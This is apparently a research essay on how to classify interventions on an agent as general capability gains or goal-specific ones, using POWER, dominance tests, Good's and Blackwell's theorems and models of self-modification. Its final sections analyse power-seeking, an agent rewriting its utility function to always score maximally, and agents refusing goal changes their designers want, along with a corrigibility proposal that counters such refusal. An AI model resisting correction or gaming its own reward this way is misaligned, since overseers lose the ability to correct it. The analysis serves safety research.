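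Interiority also fails if the list of outcomes includes an unreachable one, such as a perpetual-motion machine. Every attainable lottery gives that outcome a probability of zero, so no intervention can expand the attainable set in every direction. Unreachable outcomes therefore have to be removed from the list.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected that a similar definition of power makes it true by definition, and therefore uninteresting, that power is useful. Tarsney replies that the results are still informative, partly because survival and other familiar candidates are special cases. The objection has less force against a classification, because we want "capability-raising" to mean that an intervention helps across the goal family, and we still have to find out which interventions do.

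Permuted inclusion holds in more cases than the dominance test because it depends only on the range of an agent's options, not on which outcomes the agent can bring about. Suppose the robot could build only pumps, and new tools let it build engines and boats instead. Its range of options has grown, so permuted inclusion holds. But the robot is worse off if its goal is to build a pump, so the dominance test fails.

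Permuted inclusion doesn't even guarantee that more than half of agents prefer the wider range. In Tarsney's example, an agent can either accept a lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) or choose between two others, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the pair gives more power under permuted inclusion. But the third outcome has the same probability in all three lotteries, so only the agent's preference between the first two matters. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the single lottery, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the pair. By symmetry, the two kinds of agent are equally likely. Tarsney shows that requiring the relabelled set to lie in the interior of the larger one restores a strict majority.

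### Some options have no ranking

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know. To predict those choices, the ranking would have to meet a modest condition. A randomly generated agent must be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one, under every prior that is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform (the three conditions described earlier).

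In the proof, an agent chooses between two tools. An eliminator lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. A booster lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With four outcomes, the eliminator leaves three with a probability of 1/3 each, while the booster gives one a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

An easy-to-please agent gives a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to all the others, while a hard-to-please agent gives 1 to one outcome and 0 to all the others.

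| Agent | Expected utility with the eliminator | Expected utility with the booster |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If a prior makes all agents easy to please, they all choose the eliminator, and if it makes them all hard to please, they all choose the booster. Both priors can treat the four outcomes symmetrically. They aren't regular, because each excludes most utility functions, but we can give the excluded functions a tiny probability and almost every agent will still make the same choice. A complete ranking has to put one tool at least as high as the other, but there is a prior under which almost every agent chooses the other one. The same argument works for three or more outcomes.

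We can still calculate POWER for both tools, because POWER uses a particular prior. But if we know nothing about the agent's goals beyond Tarsney's three conditions, we can't infer from one tool's higher POWER which tool the agent will probably choose.

It also means that some interventions are neither capability-raising nor goal-specific. If an agent's eliminator is replaced with a booster, every hard-to-please goal gains 1/6 and every easy-to-please goal loses 1/6. If the family gives half of the weight to each kind, the average effect is 0 and the deviation is 1/6. The refit showed the same pattern, with equal weight on goals that gain and goals that lose, but in that case one could say which jobs benefit. Replacing the eliminator favors no outcome over any other, and its effect depends only on how many outcomes the agent would be happy with.

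Turner expected cases in the middle to be rare outside contrived examples. Tarsney's proof shows that they exist even when we treat all outcomes alike, but not how common they are. The trade-off doesn't look very contrived to me, since people often have to choose between avoiding the worst result and improving their chances of the best one.

### When the tests disagree

The table applies both tests to the workshop, with equal weights, and adds two new cases. In one, the robot gets both the processor and the jig. In the other, its motors wear out and every job takes twice as long.

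| Intervention | Effect profile | Average | Deviation | Smallest entry | No goal loses | Every goal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Jig | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.73 | 0 | yes | no |
| Refit | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | no | no |
| Processor and jig | (5, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.73 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Worn motors | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | no | no |

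The processor and the jig together help every goal, so they pass both versions of the dominance test. But their deviation is as large as the jig's alone, because adding the same amount to every entry doesn't change how far the entries are from their average. The worn motors have zero deviation, although they make every goal harder. A low deviation therefore means only that an intervention affects the goals about equally, and we need the average to know whether it helps them.

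The deviation is the right measure if an AI will serve several people, or several of one person's values, and we want to avoid shifting the balance between them. The processor and the jig together would shift the balance towards people who want brackets, even though everyone would finish their work faster. If we want to know whether an agent would be better off whatever its goal, we should use the dominance test, because a large average gain can hide a loss for the goal the agent actually has.

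The dominance test also doesn't depend on the weights, as long as every goal has some, whereas the spread test does. With 0.85 of the weight on brackets, the jig's average rises from 1 to 3.4 and its deviation falls from 1.73 to 1.43, but three of the four jobs still gain nothing. But one minor loss is enough to fail the dominance test. A new tool that doubled the speed of three jobs but made the fourth 1% slower by taking up floor space would fail, although most people would still call it a general improvement.

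### Choosing a cut-off

Few real interventions will have a deviation of exactly zero, so the spread test needs a cut-off. A fixed number of halvings would be hard to justify, because a deviation of 0.5 is large for an intervention with an average of 0.1 and small for one with an average of 5. It makes more sense to compare the deviation with the average, and a standard result in probability, Cantelli's inequality, shows what such a comparison guarantees. If the average is positive, the share of the prior weight on goals that gain is at least

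$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If the deviation is smaller than the average, the formula gives more than one half. So if "most" means more than half of the weight, we can call an intervention capability-raising whenever $m > 0$ and $\sigma < m$. If we want at least 90% of the weight to gain, the deviation must be no more than a third of the average. For the jig, the formula gives $1/(1+3)$, or 25%, which is exactly the weight on brackets.

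The guarantee does not hold in reverse. Suppose the robot got the processor together with a better jig that let it make brackets 64 times faster. The profile would be (7, 1, 1, 1), with an average of 2.5 and a deviation of 2.6, so the intervention would just miss the cut-off even though every job takes at most half as long as before. When an intervention misses the cut-off, we should check the smallest entry before calling it goal-specific. Here the smallest entry is 1, so we can describe the effect as one halving for every goal and six more for brackets, which is more informative than calling it either general or goal-specific.

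The dominance test can allow small losses. One reasonable limit is the measurement error, because if we can't time a job to within 1%, we can't tell whether a tool has made it 1% slower. To allow larger losses, we need to explain why they don't matter for any of the goals. That may be easy for workshop jobs, but it is harder if one of the goals is to keep people safe.

Both cut-offs also depend on what we count as one intervention. The processor and the jig together count as capability-raising because their combined deviation is smaller than their combined average, but the jig alone does not. Someone could therefore get a specialised tool classified as capability-raising by bundling it with a general upgrade. We should classify the parts of a change separately if they can be installed separately.

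## Interventions that sharpen what the agent perceives

A sharper camera seems as general an improvement as a faster processor, since a robot that can see more should do at least as well at any goal. Decision theorists have proved a version of this claim, but the proof relies on assumptions that a real camera may not meet. Even when it meets them, the camera can help with some goals a great deal and with others not at all. It can also give the robot goals that it could not have had before, so we have to decide which goals to count.

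### Good's theorem

In 1967, the mathematician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle about betting on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything we know about the race. Both can be correct, so the puzzle is why we should bet according to the second.

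Suppose the agent has to choose an action $j$. The world is in state $i$ with probability $P(i)$, and the action then pays $u_{ij}$. Before choosing, the agent can make an observation, which gives the result $k$ with probability $P(k \mid i)$. The amount that result $k$ contributes to the expected payoff of action $j$ is

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(i)\,P(k \mid i)\,u_{ij}.$$

An agent that acts without looking has to pick one action for all the results, while an agent that looks can pick a different one for each. Their expected payoffs are the right and left sides of

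$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

Looking before acting can't lower the agent's expected payoff, because the agent could still take the same action every time. According to *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), the information is worth nothing exactly when one action is best whatever the agent learns.

Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. Torsell describes Hosiasson's example of a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that will work only in fine weather. A free forecast can help the photographer only if it could change that decision.

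The inequality holds for any payoffs, and therefore for every goal in the family, so free information passes the version of the dominance test in which no goal may lose. Tarsney reaches the same conclusion by looking at lotteries. An agent that accepts the information can still plan to take the same action whatever it learns, and this plan gives the same lottery it would have had without the information. Free information can therefore only add to the set of attainable lotteries, a relation Tarsney calls inclusion.

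### Blackwell's ordering

Good compared looking with not looking. The statistician David Blackwell compared one source of information with another, in papers of 1951 and 1953. Blackwell called any such source an *experiment*, so a camera is an experiment too. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three conditions that Blackwell proved equivalent:

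- *Garbling*: we can reproduce the second experiment's signals by adding noise to the first's, without looking at the world again.
- *Feasibility*: any strategy the agent could carry out with the second experiment, it could also carry out with the first.
- *Universal preference*: every agent that maximises expected payoff does at least as well with the first, whatever its goal and its prior beliefs.

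The third condition is again the dominance test, and the second resembles inclusion. The first is the most useful here because it doesn't involve goals. If we can blur the new camera's pictures until they are just like the old camera's, we know the new camera is at least as good for every goal, without having to list or weight the goals.

The ordering leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. For example, a thermal camera works in the dark but can't read a label, so neither it nor an ordinary camera is a garbled version of the other. Adding the thermal camera won't make any goal harder to achieve, but swapping one camera for the other can. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the ordering quite demanding and proposes a looser relation, in which one experiment has to be more informative only conditional on some event.

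### When looking does harm

Good's theorem assumes that the agent can look without giving anything up and without changing what it is looking at. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms uses an Abbott and Costello film to illustrate how the second assumption can fail. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he lights it beforehand to check, which shows that it was dry but uses it up.

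An observation that uses resources does no harm if the robot can decline to make it, because the robot will make it only for goals where it is worth the resources. But a heavy camera drains the battery whatever the robot is doing, so the robot does slightly worse at goals the pictures don't help with. Tarsney accepts that information is almost never free, but still thinks the theorem is a useful approximation. That seems right for a camera that takes 1% of the battery, but not for one that takes half.

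The agent must also use the evidence well, and be sure in advance that it will. Skyrms imagines agents who should not want to look at the evidence, such as a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst available action. A more ordinary failure is being unable to ignore a signal. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that are unsure of the probabilities themselves and judge each plan by the worst case. Free information can't hurt such an agent if the agent can ignore it, but it can if the agent has to act on it. For example, if the workshop robot stops whenever its camera shows a possible obstacle, a more sensitive camera would make it stop for shadows too, and all four jobs would take longer.

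Other people may also react to what the agent knows. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can leave people worse off. Suppose two workshops have agreed to compensate each other for faulty deliveries. If one gets a scanner that shows, before it orders, which deliveries will be faulty, the other has good reason to end the agreement, and both lose their insurance.

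Another exception is that agents who treat their own choices as evidence may refuse free information. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Skyrms adds a free offer to look inside the opaque box first. An evidential decision theorist who looked would then take both boxes, whatever was inside. Taking both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so they would refuse to look.

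Each of these exceptions affects the classification of an intervention differently. The cost of a camera can be counted separately, like the time for fitting the processor. For a robot that can't ignore its camera, attainable value must be based on what the robot will actually do, not on the best available plan.

### Four kinds of part

Now suppose all the assumptions hold. Four kinds of part arrive at the workshop equally often: large steel (1), large aluminium (2), small steel (3) and small aluminium (4). The robot can see a part's size but not its material, so it can only tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}. A new camera would let it tell all four kinds apart.

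The robot puts each part into one of two bins, and its goal specifies the right bin for each kind. There are $2^4 = 16$ such goals.

| Goal | Number of goals | Success when seeing size only | Success with the new camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put everything in one bin | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Separate large from small, {1, 2} from {3, 4} | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Separate one kind from the other three | 8 | 75% | 100% |
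| Separate steel from aluminium, {1, 3} from {2, 4} | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Separate {1, 4} from {2, 3} | 2 | 50% | 100% |

The camera helps with 12 of the 16 goals and hurts none, but the gains are uneven. A robot that sorts by size doesn't benefit, while a robot that sorts by metal goes from guessing to never making a mistake.

This contradicts the claim in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* that an AI whose model of the world is a garbling of reality will decide suboptimally for any objective. Blackwell's theorem implies only that a garbled view is never better. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) makes a more careful claim, that a wide variety of goals require an agent to have some information about its world, but some tasks don't require a full model.

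The share of goals that gain is also 3/4 if the payoffs can take any value. Suppose the payoff for each combination of part and bin is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and let $D_i$ be the payoff for putting part $i$ in the first bin minus the payoff for putting it in the second. Each $D_i$ is then equally likely to be positive or negative, and is almost never zero.

When the robot sees only size, it must treat both kinds of large part alike, so it uses the first bin if $D_1 + D_2$ is positive. With the new camera, it can look at $D_1$ and $D_2$ separately. If they have the same sign, both kinds belong in the same bin, which the robot was already using. If they have opposite signs, which has probability 1/2, one kind was going into the wrong bin, and the robot gains by moving it. The same is true of the small parts, independently. The camera is therefore useless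 only if both pairs have matching signs, which has probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. It helps the robot with the other 3/4 of goals.

The part that was going into the wrong bin is the one for which the choice of bin matters less, and each kind makes up a quarter of the deliveries. If the signs for the large parts differ, their contribution to the gain is therefore

$$\tfrac14 \min(|D_1|, |D_2|),$$

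and the small parts contribute in the same way. If the payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, half of the goals gain in just one of the two pairs, by 0.05 on average, and a quarter gain in both, by 0.10 on average. Over all goals, the average payoff rises by 0.05, from 0.617 to 0.667. The standard deviation of the gains is 0.054, slightly more than the average, so the camera just misses the cut-off of the spread test. For the 16 sorting goals, the average gain is 0.25 and the deviation is 0.18, so it passes. Three quarters of the goals gain in both cases and none lose, but the label changes because small gains are more common in the first.

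We shouldn't read much into the figure of 3/4 either, because it depends on the number of bins and kinds of part. With three bins, the camera is useless only if the same bin is best for both members of each pair. The probability of that is 1/9, so 8/9 of goals gain. With two bins and twenty kinds of part in ten indistinguishable pairs, 99.9% gain. Assuming independent payoffs makes every detail matter to almost every goal. If only one customer in a hundred cares what the parts are made of, we should put about 1% of the weight on goals that depend on the material, and the camera then counts as goal-specific.

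Replacing one sense with another helps some goals and hurts others. If the robot got a metal detector but lost its ability to see size, the two goals of sorting by metal would rise from 50% to 100%, the two goals of sorting by size would fall from 100% to 50%, and the other 12 wouldn't change.

### Goals that need the new camera

We have assumed so far that the robot could have the goal of sorting by metal before it could see the difference. That makes sense if its goals are about the parts themselves, or if a person gives it orders. But if its goals are rewards attached to what it can perceive, it had only four sorting goals before the new camera, one for each way of assigning large and small parts to the two bins. The camera helps none of these four, but it does help the other 12 of the 16 goals that the robot can have afterwards.

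A new distinction can still help the robot achieve an old goal. Suppose steel needs a slower drill than aluminium. A robot that can tell the two metals apart will break fewer drill bits and finish its brackets sooner, even though the goal "finish the brackets" doesn't mention metal. Many improvements in perception are like this. Seeing in dim light, for example, helps the robot pick up tools for nearly any job. We can measure these improvements with the old goal family, and they give the strongest argument that better perception raises capability.

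The problem is harder for measures that construct the goals from the agent's model of the world. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham considered making each final state a separate goal but decided against it, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". For example, under their formula, a person who can bring about any of four final states with certainty has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. Suppose a finer model then splits each state into two equally likely versions, and the person can't control which one occurs. There are now eight goals, each attainable with a probability of 1/2. With $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, the person has $\log_2(8 \times \tfrac14) = 1$ bit. Their measured power has halved because the model now includes a detail they can't control. If they could control it, they would have 3 bits.

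Heitzig and Potham instead use sets of states as goals. If we keep the same four goals and put both versions of each state into the corresponding set, the person still has 2 bits. But the finer model also allows sets that the old one couldn't express, and somebody still has to decide whether to add them as goals.

### Rewards for whole histories

POWER has the same problem in an extreme form, because it is the same in every state if each history gets an independent reward, as we saw with the action log. Suppose the robot has two actions at each step and three steps left, and only complete histories get rewards. It can then choose among $2^3 = 8$ histories. If their rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the highest reward averages 8/9, even if the robot's arms are locked in a box.

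Rewards along the way don't change this, because the agent still faces the same kind of random tree wherever it starts. Sharper senses can have a similar effect without an explicit log. If a camera shows every scratch and tyre mark, the robot may be able to work out its whole history from the current picture.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes an objection that POWER depends on arbitrary choices about how to describe the state, such as whether it includes a blog that nobody reads, where a student writes about every action. Turner used to agree with such objections but now thinks they are wrong, because we can't describe the states however we like. The Markov decision process is determined by how the agent encodes its observations and actions and by how its task works.

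Turner's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can kill the player. If we vary the reward function but keep the rules, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, because a dead player is stuck on one "game over" screen. The agent encodes this screen as a single state, which we can check. Turner accepts that if the agent encoded it as "5 googolplex" different states that look alike to us, optimal players would tend to die at once, because dying would give them so many places to end up.

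This answer works well for comparing two situations for the same agent, but not for comparing an agent before and after its senses improve, because the improvement changes the encoding. The two values of POWER are averages over different sets of reward functions, so a difference between them may come from the agent's new abilities, its new goals, or both. For example, a more detailed "game over" screen could raise the POWER of dying without letting the player do anything new in the rest of the game.

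### Translating goals into a new model

The simplest remedy is to keep the old goals. For the robot with a log, this means giving each state the reward it would have had without the log. POWER then returns to its previous values, and locking the robot's arms in a box again lowers it. The same method works whenever the new model only adds detail, because we can tell which old state each new one belongs to. For example, "large part" still has a clear meaning once the robot can see that some large parts are steel.

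The old model may also be wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If we replace its model with a quantum one, the new model may not refer to atoms. The agent's *ontology*, its account of what exists, has changed, and its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

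De Blanc's remedy is to match states in the new model with states in the old one. A mapping $\phi$ assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utility function $U$ over that distribution. To find $\phi$, a program searches for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as accurately as possible.

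de Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. The best of ten runs mapped both ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. The new middle location mapped to each of the old middle locations with a probability of about one half.

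Translating goals this way works well for the agent's original goal but less well for a whole goal family. Suppose the family has one goal for standing at each of the four old locations. Translating it gives four goals, but the corridor now has five locations. The new middle location is worth about 0.5 under two of the goals and nothing under the others, so no goal in the family ranks it first. An intervention that only made it easier to stand in the middle could look useless, even though an agent that had known about all five locations might have wanted to stand there.

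de Blanc presents the method as ad hoc, suited only to certain kinds of model, and impractical for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, and lists replaced sensors as a problem for later work. So it covers an agent that draws better conclusions from the same camera, but not one that gets a new camera. De Blanc mentions that one could avoid the crisis by defining goals entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, but rejects this because designers care about the world and not about a signal the agent might manipulate. A new camera would change that kind of goal too.

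### Old goals, new goals and their weights

The remaining remedy is to include the new goals and choose how much weight to give them. If all 16 sorting goals have equal weight, the new camera helps with goals that carry 75% of the total. That share falls to 50% if the four old goals have half of the weight and the 12 new ones have the other half, and to zero if the old goals have all of it.

Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how to assign probabilities to possibilities we hadn't thought of before. London and Mohseni describe one answer, *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If we apply this to the goal prior, goals that were equally likely before the camera was added are equally likely afterwards. But the rule doesn't set the total weight of the new goals, which determines the camera's label.

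London and Mohseni themselves relax the rule, because people can discover that their old goals were less definite than they seemed. In their example, an arborist and a baker arguing over a rare orange think they can either fight over it or split it, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Faithfully translating "get as much of the orange as possible" into the more detailed description would miss that they want different parts. London and Mohseni suggest that the value we give an option now should equal the value we expect it to have, on average, after we have thought about it more carefully.

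Suppose the sorting robot's owner thinks that putting large parts in the first bin is better by 0.2 on average. After seeing which parts are steel, the owner learns that the first bin is better by 0.8 for steel and worse by 0.4 for aluminium. The average is still 0.2, but the robot can now put the aluminium in the second bin, which raises the average gain from 0.2 to 0.4. By the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, the camera helps only if the owner might want to treat the two metals differently.

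The best remedy depends on what we want to know. To find out whether an agent has become more capable, we should translate its old goals and compare its performance on those. Otherwise we would count goals it couldn't have had. We should list the new goals separately, with their own weights, like goals that change from impossible to possible. To find out what the agent might do next, we need both lists and need to know how the agent will translate its goals. de Blanc's program found several mappings even for a corridor with five locations. If the agent uses a different mapping from ours, we will have measured the camera's effect on goals that the agent doesn't have.

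## Interventions in which the agent changes itself

A chess program that doubles its search speed will win more games, but its POWER stays the same. POWER is calculated assuming perfect play, so better decision-making can't raise it. The workshop's processor raised attainable value only because we counted the robot's computing time as part of each job.

Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, gave a more drastic example in a short talk. Suppose a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Human brains aren't secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate every soldier watching. An optimal policy would start with those twitches and then carry out the actions that best achieve the goal. Your average optimal value is therefore still high, even though you don't know the twitches and couldn't work them out in time.

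### Power relative to an algorithm

Turner's preferred solution is to average what a particular algorithm would achieve. Let $A$ be an algorithm that takes a reward function $R$ and produces a policy $A(R)$. If we replace the optimal value with the value of this policy, and keep the rest of the POWER formula, we get

$$\text{POWER}^{A}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^{A(R)}_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

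Suppose a robot can choose among nine rooms, whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It needs a minute to assess how well a room serves its goal, and it has to choose after two minutes. It takes the better of the two rooms it has assessed, so it averages 2/3. If it thinks twice as fast, it can assess four rooms and averages 4/5. Its POWER is 9/10 in both cases, because POWER assumes that it always picks the best of the nine rooms.

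In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham include a rationality parameter in their measure of human power to account for imperfect thinking. At zero, a person's deliberate choices are random, and as the parameter grows, they approach the best available. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a separate button for each. They press the right button 73% of the time when the parameter is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. Their power (with $\zeta = 2$) rises from 0.10 to 0.63 bits, although the buttons are the same. The parameter can also differ between goals, so the model can represent somebody who thinks clearly about engines but not about boats.

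The choice of baseline also matters. At the talk, Rob Miles asked whether an agent in a box that can think of a good plan for getting out already has the power it would have outside. Turner agreed that this is a problem for optimal value, and said that an agent with consistent beliefs shouldn't expect its power to grow. Self-improvement raises the same problem. A robot that can fit its own processor in eight hours can already build the boat in 28 hours instead of 40, so its measured power includes part of the processor's benefit before it has done anything. To score the processor itself, we have to compare the robot with one that can't fit it.

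### Giving the same algorithm another goal

The formula works only if we can give the algorithm a different goal. Daniel Filan asked Turner about a trained system that plays Atari games, which may have a goal somewhere in its neural network but has no obvious place to write in another one. Turner agreed that this would be a worry for anyone who wanted to compute the measure, but defended separating the goal from the algorithm as a useful abstraction for thinking about power.

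For an actual system, we have to specify how it receives the new goal. If the objective is a separate component, as Hubinger hoped, we can overwrite it. We can give a language model an instruction, and we can retrain the Atari player with a different reward. The score depends heavily on the method. The Atari player can't follow instructions, so it would score very badly if we gave it the goal that way, but it might learn a second game after some retraining. With unlimited retraining, though, we would mostly be measuring the training method.

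A reasonable rule is to change whatever specifies the goal and leave the agent's knowledge, hardware and thinking time as they were. If retraining is the only way to change the goal, every goal should get the same amount of retraining. It is harder to predict what an algorithm would find within such limits. Turner suggested restricting its data or stopping its search after a certain time, but said there were no clean answers yet.

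### Planning faster

Every goal needs some planning, but the robot with nine rooms shows that whether faster planning helps with every goal depends on how the agent uses the extra time. If the robot always assesses the rooms in the same order, doubling its speed from two rooms to four helps only when the third or fourth room is better than the first two, which is true for half the goals. If it assesses the rooms in a random order, doubling its speed helps on average with every goal, unless all nine rooms are equally good.

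Some changes that seem to improve an agent's thinking in general can also remove the guarantee that what it learns will hold in new cases. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies agents that revise how they learn, including which functions they can represent. It finds that general guarantees about performance on new examples survive only if the whole family of predictors the agent can reach by modifying itself has limited capacity. An agent that keeps enlarging this family may fit its past experience better and better but lose these guarantees, which could affect every goal that depends on learning.

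### Learning a skill

How specific a skill is depends on what other jobs have in common with the purpose the agent learned it for, although having a single purpose makes it seem more like the jig. Suppose the robot learns to drill four times faster. Drilling takes up all of the robot's time on the brackets, half on the pump, a quarter on the engine and a tenth on the boat.

| Goal | Hours before | Hours after | Halvings |
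|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 10 | 2.5 | 2.00 |
| Pump | 10 | 6.25 | 0.68 |
| Engine | 20 | 16.25 | 0.30 |
| Boat | 40 | 37 | 0.11 |

The skill helps with every goal, so it passes the dominance test. It also narrowly passes the spread test, because the average gain of 0.77 slightly exceeds the deviation of 0.74. If the robot had instead memorised a sequence of movements that works only for brackets, the profile would be (2, 0, 0, 0), with an average of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.87.

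We therefore can't classify a skill by the task the agent learned it on, or hardware by the task it was built for. Graphics processors, for example, were designed to draw images for video games but turned out to be very good at training neural networks. Learning a skill can also make other tasks harder, for instance if the robot starts to treat every part as a bracket.

### Rewriting the goal

Suppose somebody changes the robot's goal from assembling a pump to building a boat, and changes nothing else. The robot will now spend 40 hours building a boat, but its algorithm-relative power stays the same, because the average already includes what the robot would achieve with each goal. The effect profile is (0, 0, 0, 0).

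By the old goal, the change is about the worst thing that could have happened, because there would have been a pump after 10 hours and now there won't be. By the new goal, the change is the reason there will be a boat. The first list records only what the robot can do, so we need a second list of the goals it will actually achieve. This second list was (0, 1, 0, 0) before the change and is (0, 0, 0, 1) after it.

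A rewrite that changes only the agent's goal is an idealisation. In a neural network, the same weights may hold both goals and skills, so training the network towards a new goal can also change how well it would pursue other goals. The effect profile would then no longer be all zeros, and we would have to measure it.

### A machine fit only for making paperclips

Averaging over goals can give a very specialised agent a strangely low score. When Edouard Harris computed POWER for simulated agents in small mazes, a commenter asked why we should average over goals at all. A machine might be built to be extremely bad at everything except making paperclips, but if it were superhuman at that, people would still call it powerful.

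Suppose the machine is certain to achieve its paperclip goal but has no chance at the other 99 of 100 equally weighted goals. Its average chance of success is 0.01, lower than that of someone with a 5% chance at each goal. Heitzig and Potham's measure assigns $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits to a single certain goal.

Harris replied that such a machine would first accumulate POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into a giant computer, which would be just as useful for making thumbtacks or safety pins. It would then use up all of this POWER making paperclips. This explains why the machine's position would be powerful, since almost any capable agent would like to own a giant computer. It doesn't justify using the average to measure the machine itself, which by assumption couldn't use the computer to make thumbtacks.

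A better reply relies on *retargetability*. An agent is retargetable if we can give it a different goal and it pursues that goal with its abilities intact. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), use a related but broader definition, in which changing a decision-maker's parameters switches it from one kind of outcome to another. In their example, Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. If these have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a player that maximises utility chooses the ghost and dies. Swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit makes the player choose that fruit instead. A player that chooses the ghost whatever the utilities isn't retargetable.

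They apply the idea to the process that trains an agent, not to the finished agent. Even if the paperclip machine can do only one thing, the process that produced it could probably have produced an equally good thumbtack machine. They speculate that better training methods are more retargetable, and illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. An older method called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so switching the reward from the key in that room to a sword further on makes no difference. A method that explores more widely can learn to fetch either.

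This reply works well if the machine can redesign itself or build successors, because the general ability then belongs to the machine too. It works less well if somebody else built the machine and nobody can change its goal. Such a machine could still buy up all the steel. Its low average correctly reflects how few goals it could serve, but doesn't measure how much it could do in pursuit of the one it has. Turner and Tadepalli list decision-makers that can't be retargeted among the cases where their results don't apply.

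The definition of retargetability also doesn't require competence. A player that picks at random among two fruits and one ghost counts as retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, simply because there are more fruits. To show that an agent has general ability, we still have to measure how well it does with each new goal.

### Which changes an agent would accept

Whether an agent would change itself depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at each step, both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The paper assumes the agent can make any such change at any time, and compares three ways of evaluating the result.

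A *hedonistic* agent scores each future situation with the utility function it will have by then, so its best plan is to adopt one that gives everything the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a program meant to win at chess that finds a bug letting it rewrite its utility function to always return 1, after which it has nothing to gain from playing well.

An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function, but predicts its later actions as if it hadn't changed itself. Every self-change therefore looks equally good to it, and it may damage itself by accident.

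A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but expects its future self to act on whatever changes it makes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, it will make only changes that leave its later actions optimal under its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as ones that save computing time. We can apply the same rule to the workshop, assuming each change uses no time or resources.

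| Self-change | Robot that wants a pump | Robot that wants brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Faster planning for every job | accepts | accepts |
| Bracket routine that affects nothing else | indifferent | accepts |
| Bracket routine that slows down pumps | refuses | accepts |
| Goal rewritten to building a boat | refuses | refuses |

The effect profile and the robot's goal are enough to predict its answer to the first three changes, but not to the last. The robot refuses the last change, even though it has no effect on what the robot can do, because the robot's current goal would no longer be achieved, as the second list shows.

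The proof assumes that the rest of the world doesn't respond when the agent changes itself, but in reality it often does. The commenter who raised the paperclip machine also described a buyer and a seller who would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a used car. If the buyer credibly commits to paying no more than $5,000, the seller's best move is to accept that price, so the buyer does better by giving up options. A realistic agent might likewise accept a new goal if doing so would change how other people treat it.

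Realistic agents also resist changes that their designers want to make, even to correct a mistake in the original goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to construct goals that avoids this resistance. The agent plans as if its goal would persist even when an update arrives through a designated channel, so it expects to gain nothing by blocking the update.

### Small mistakes in choosing changes

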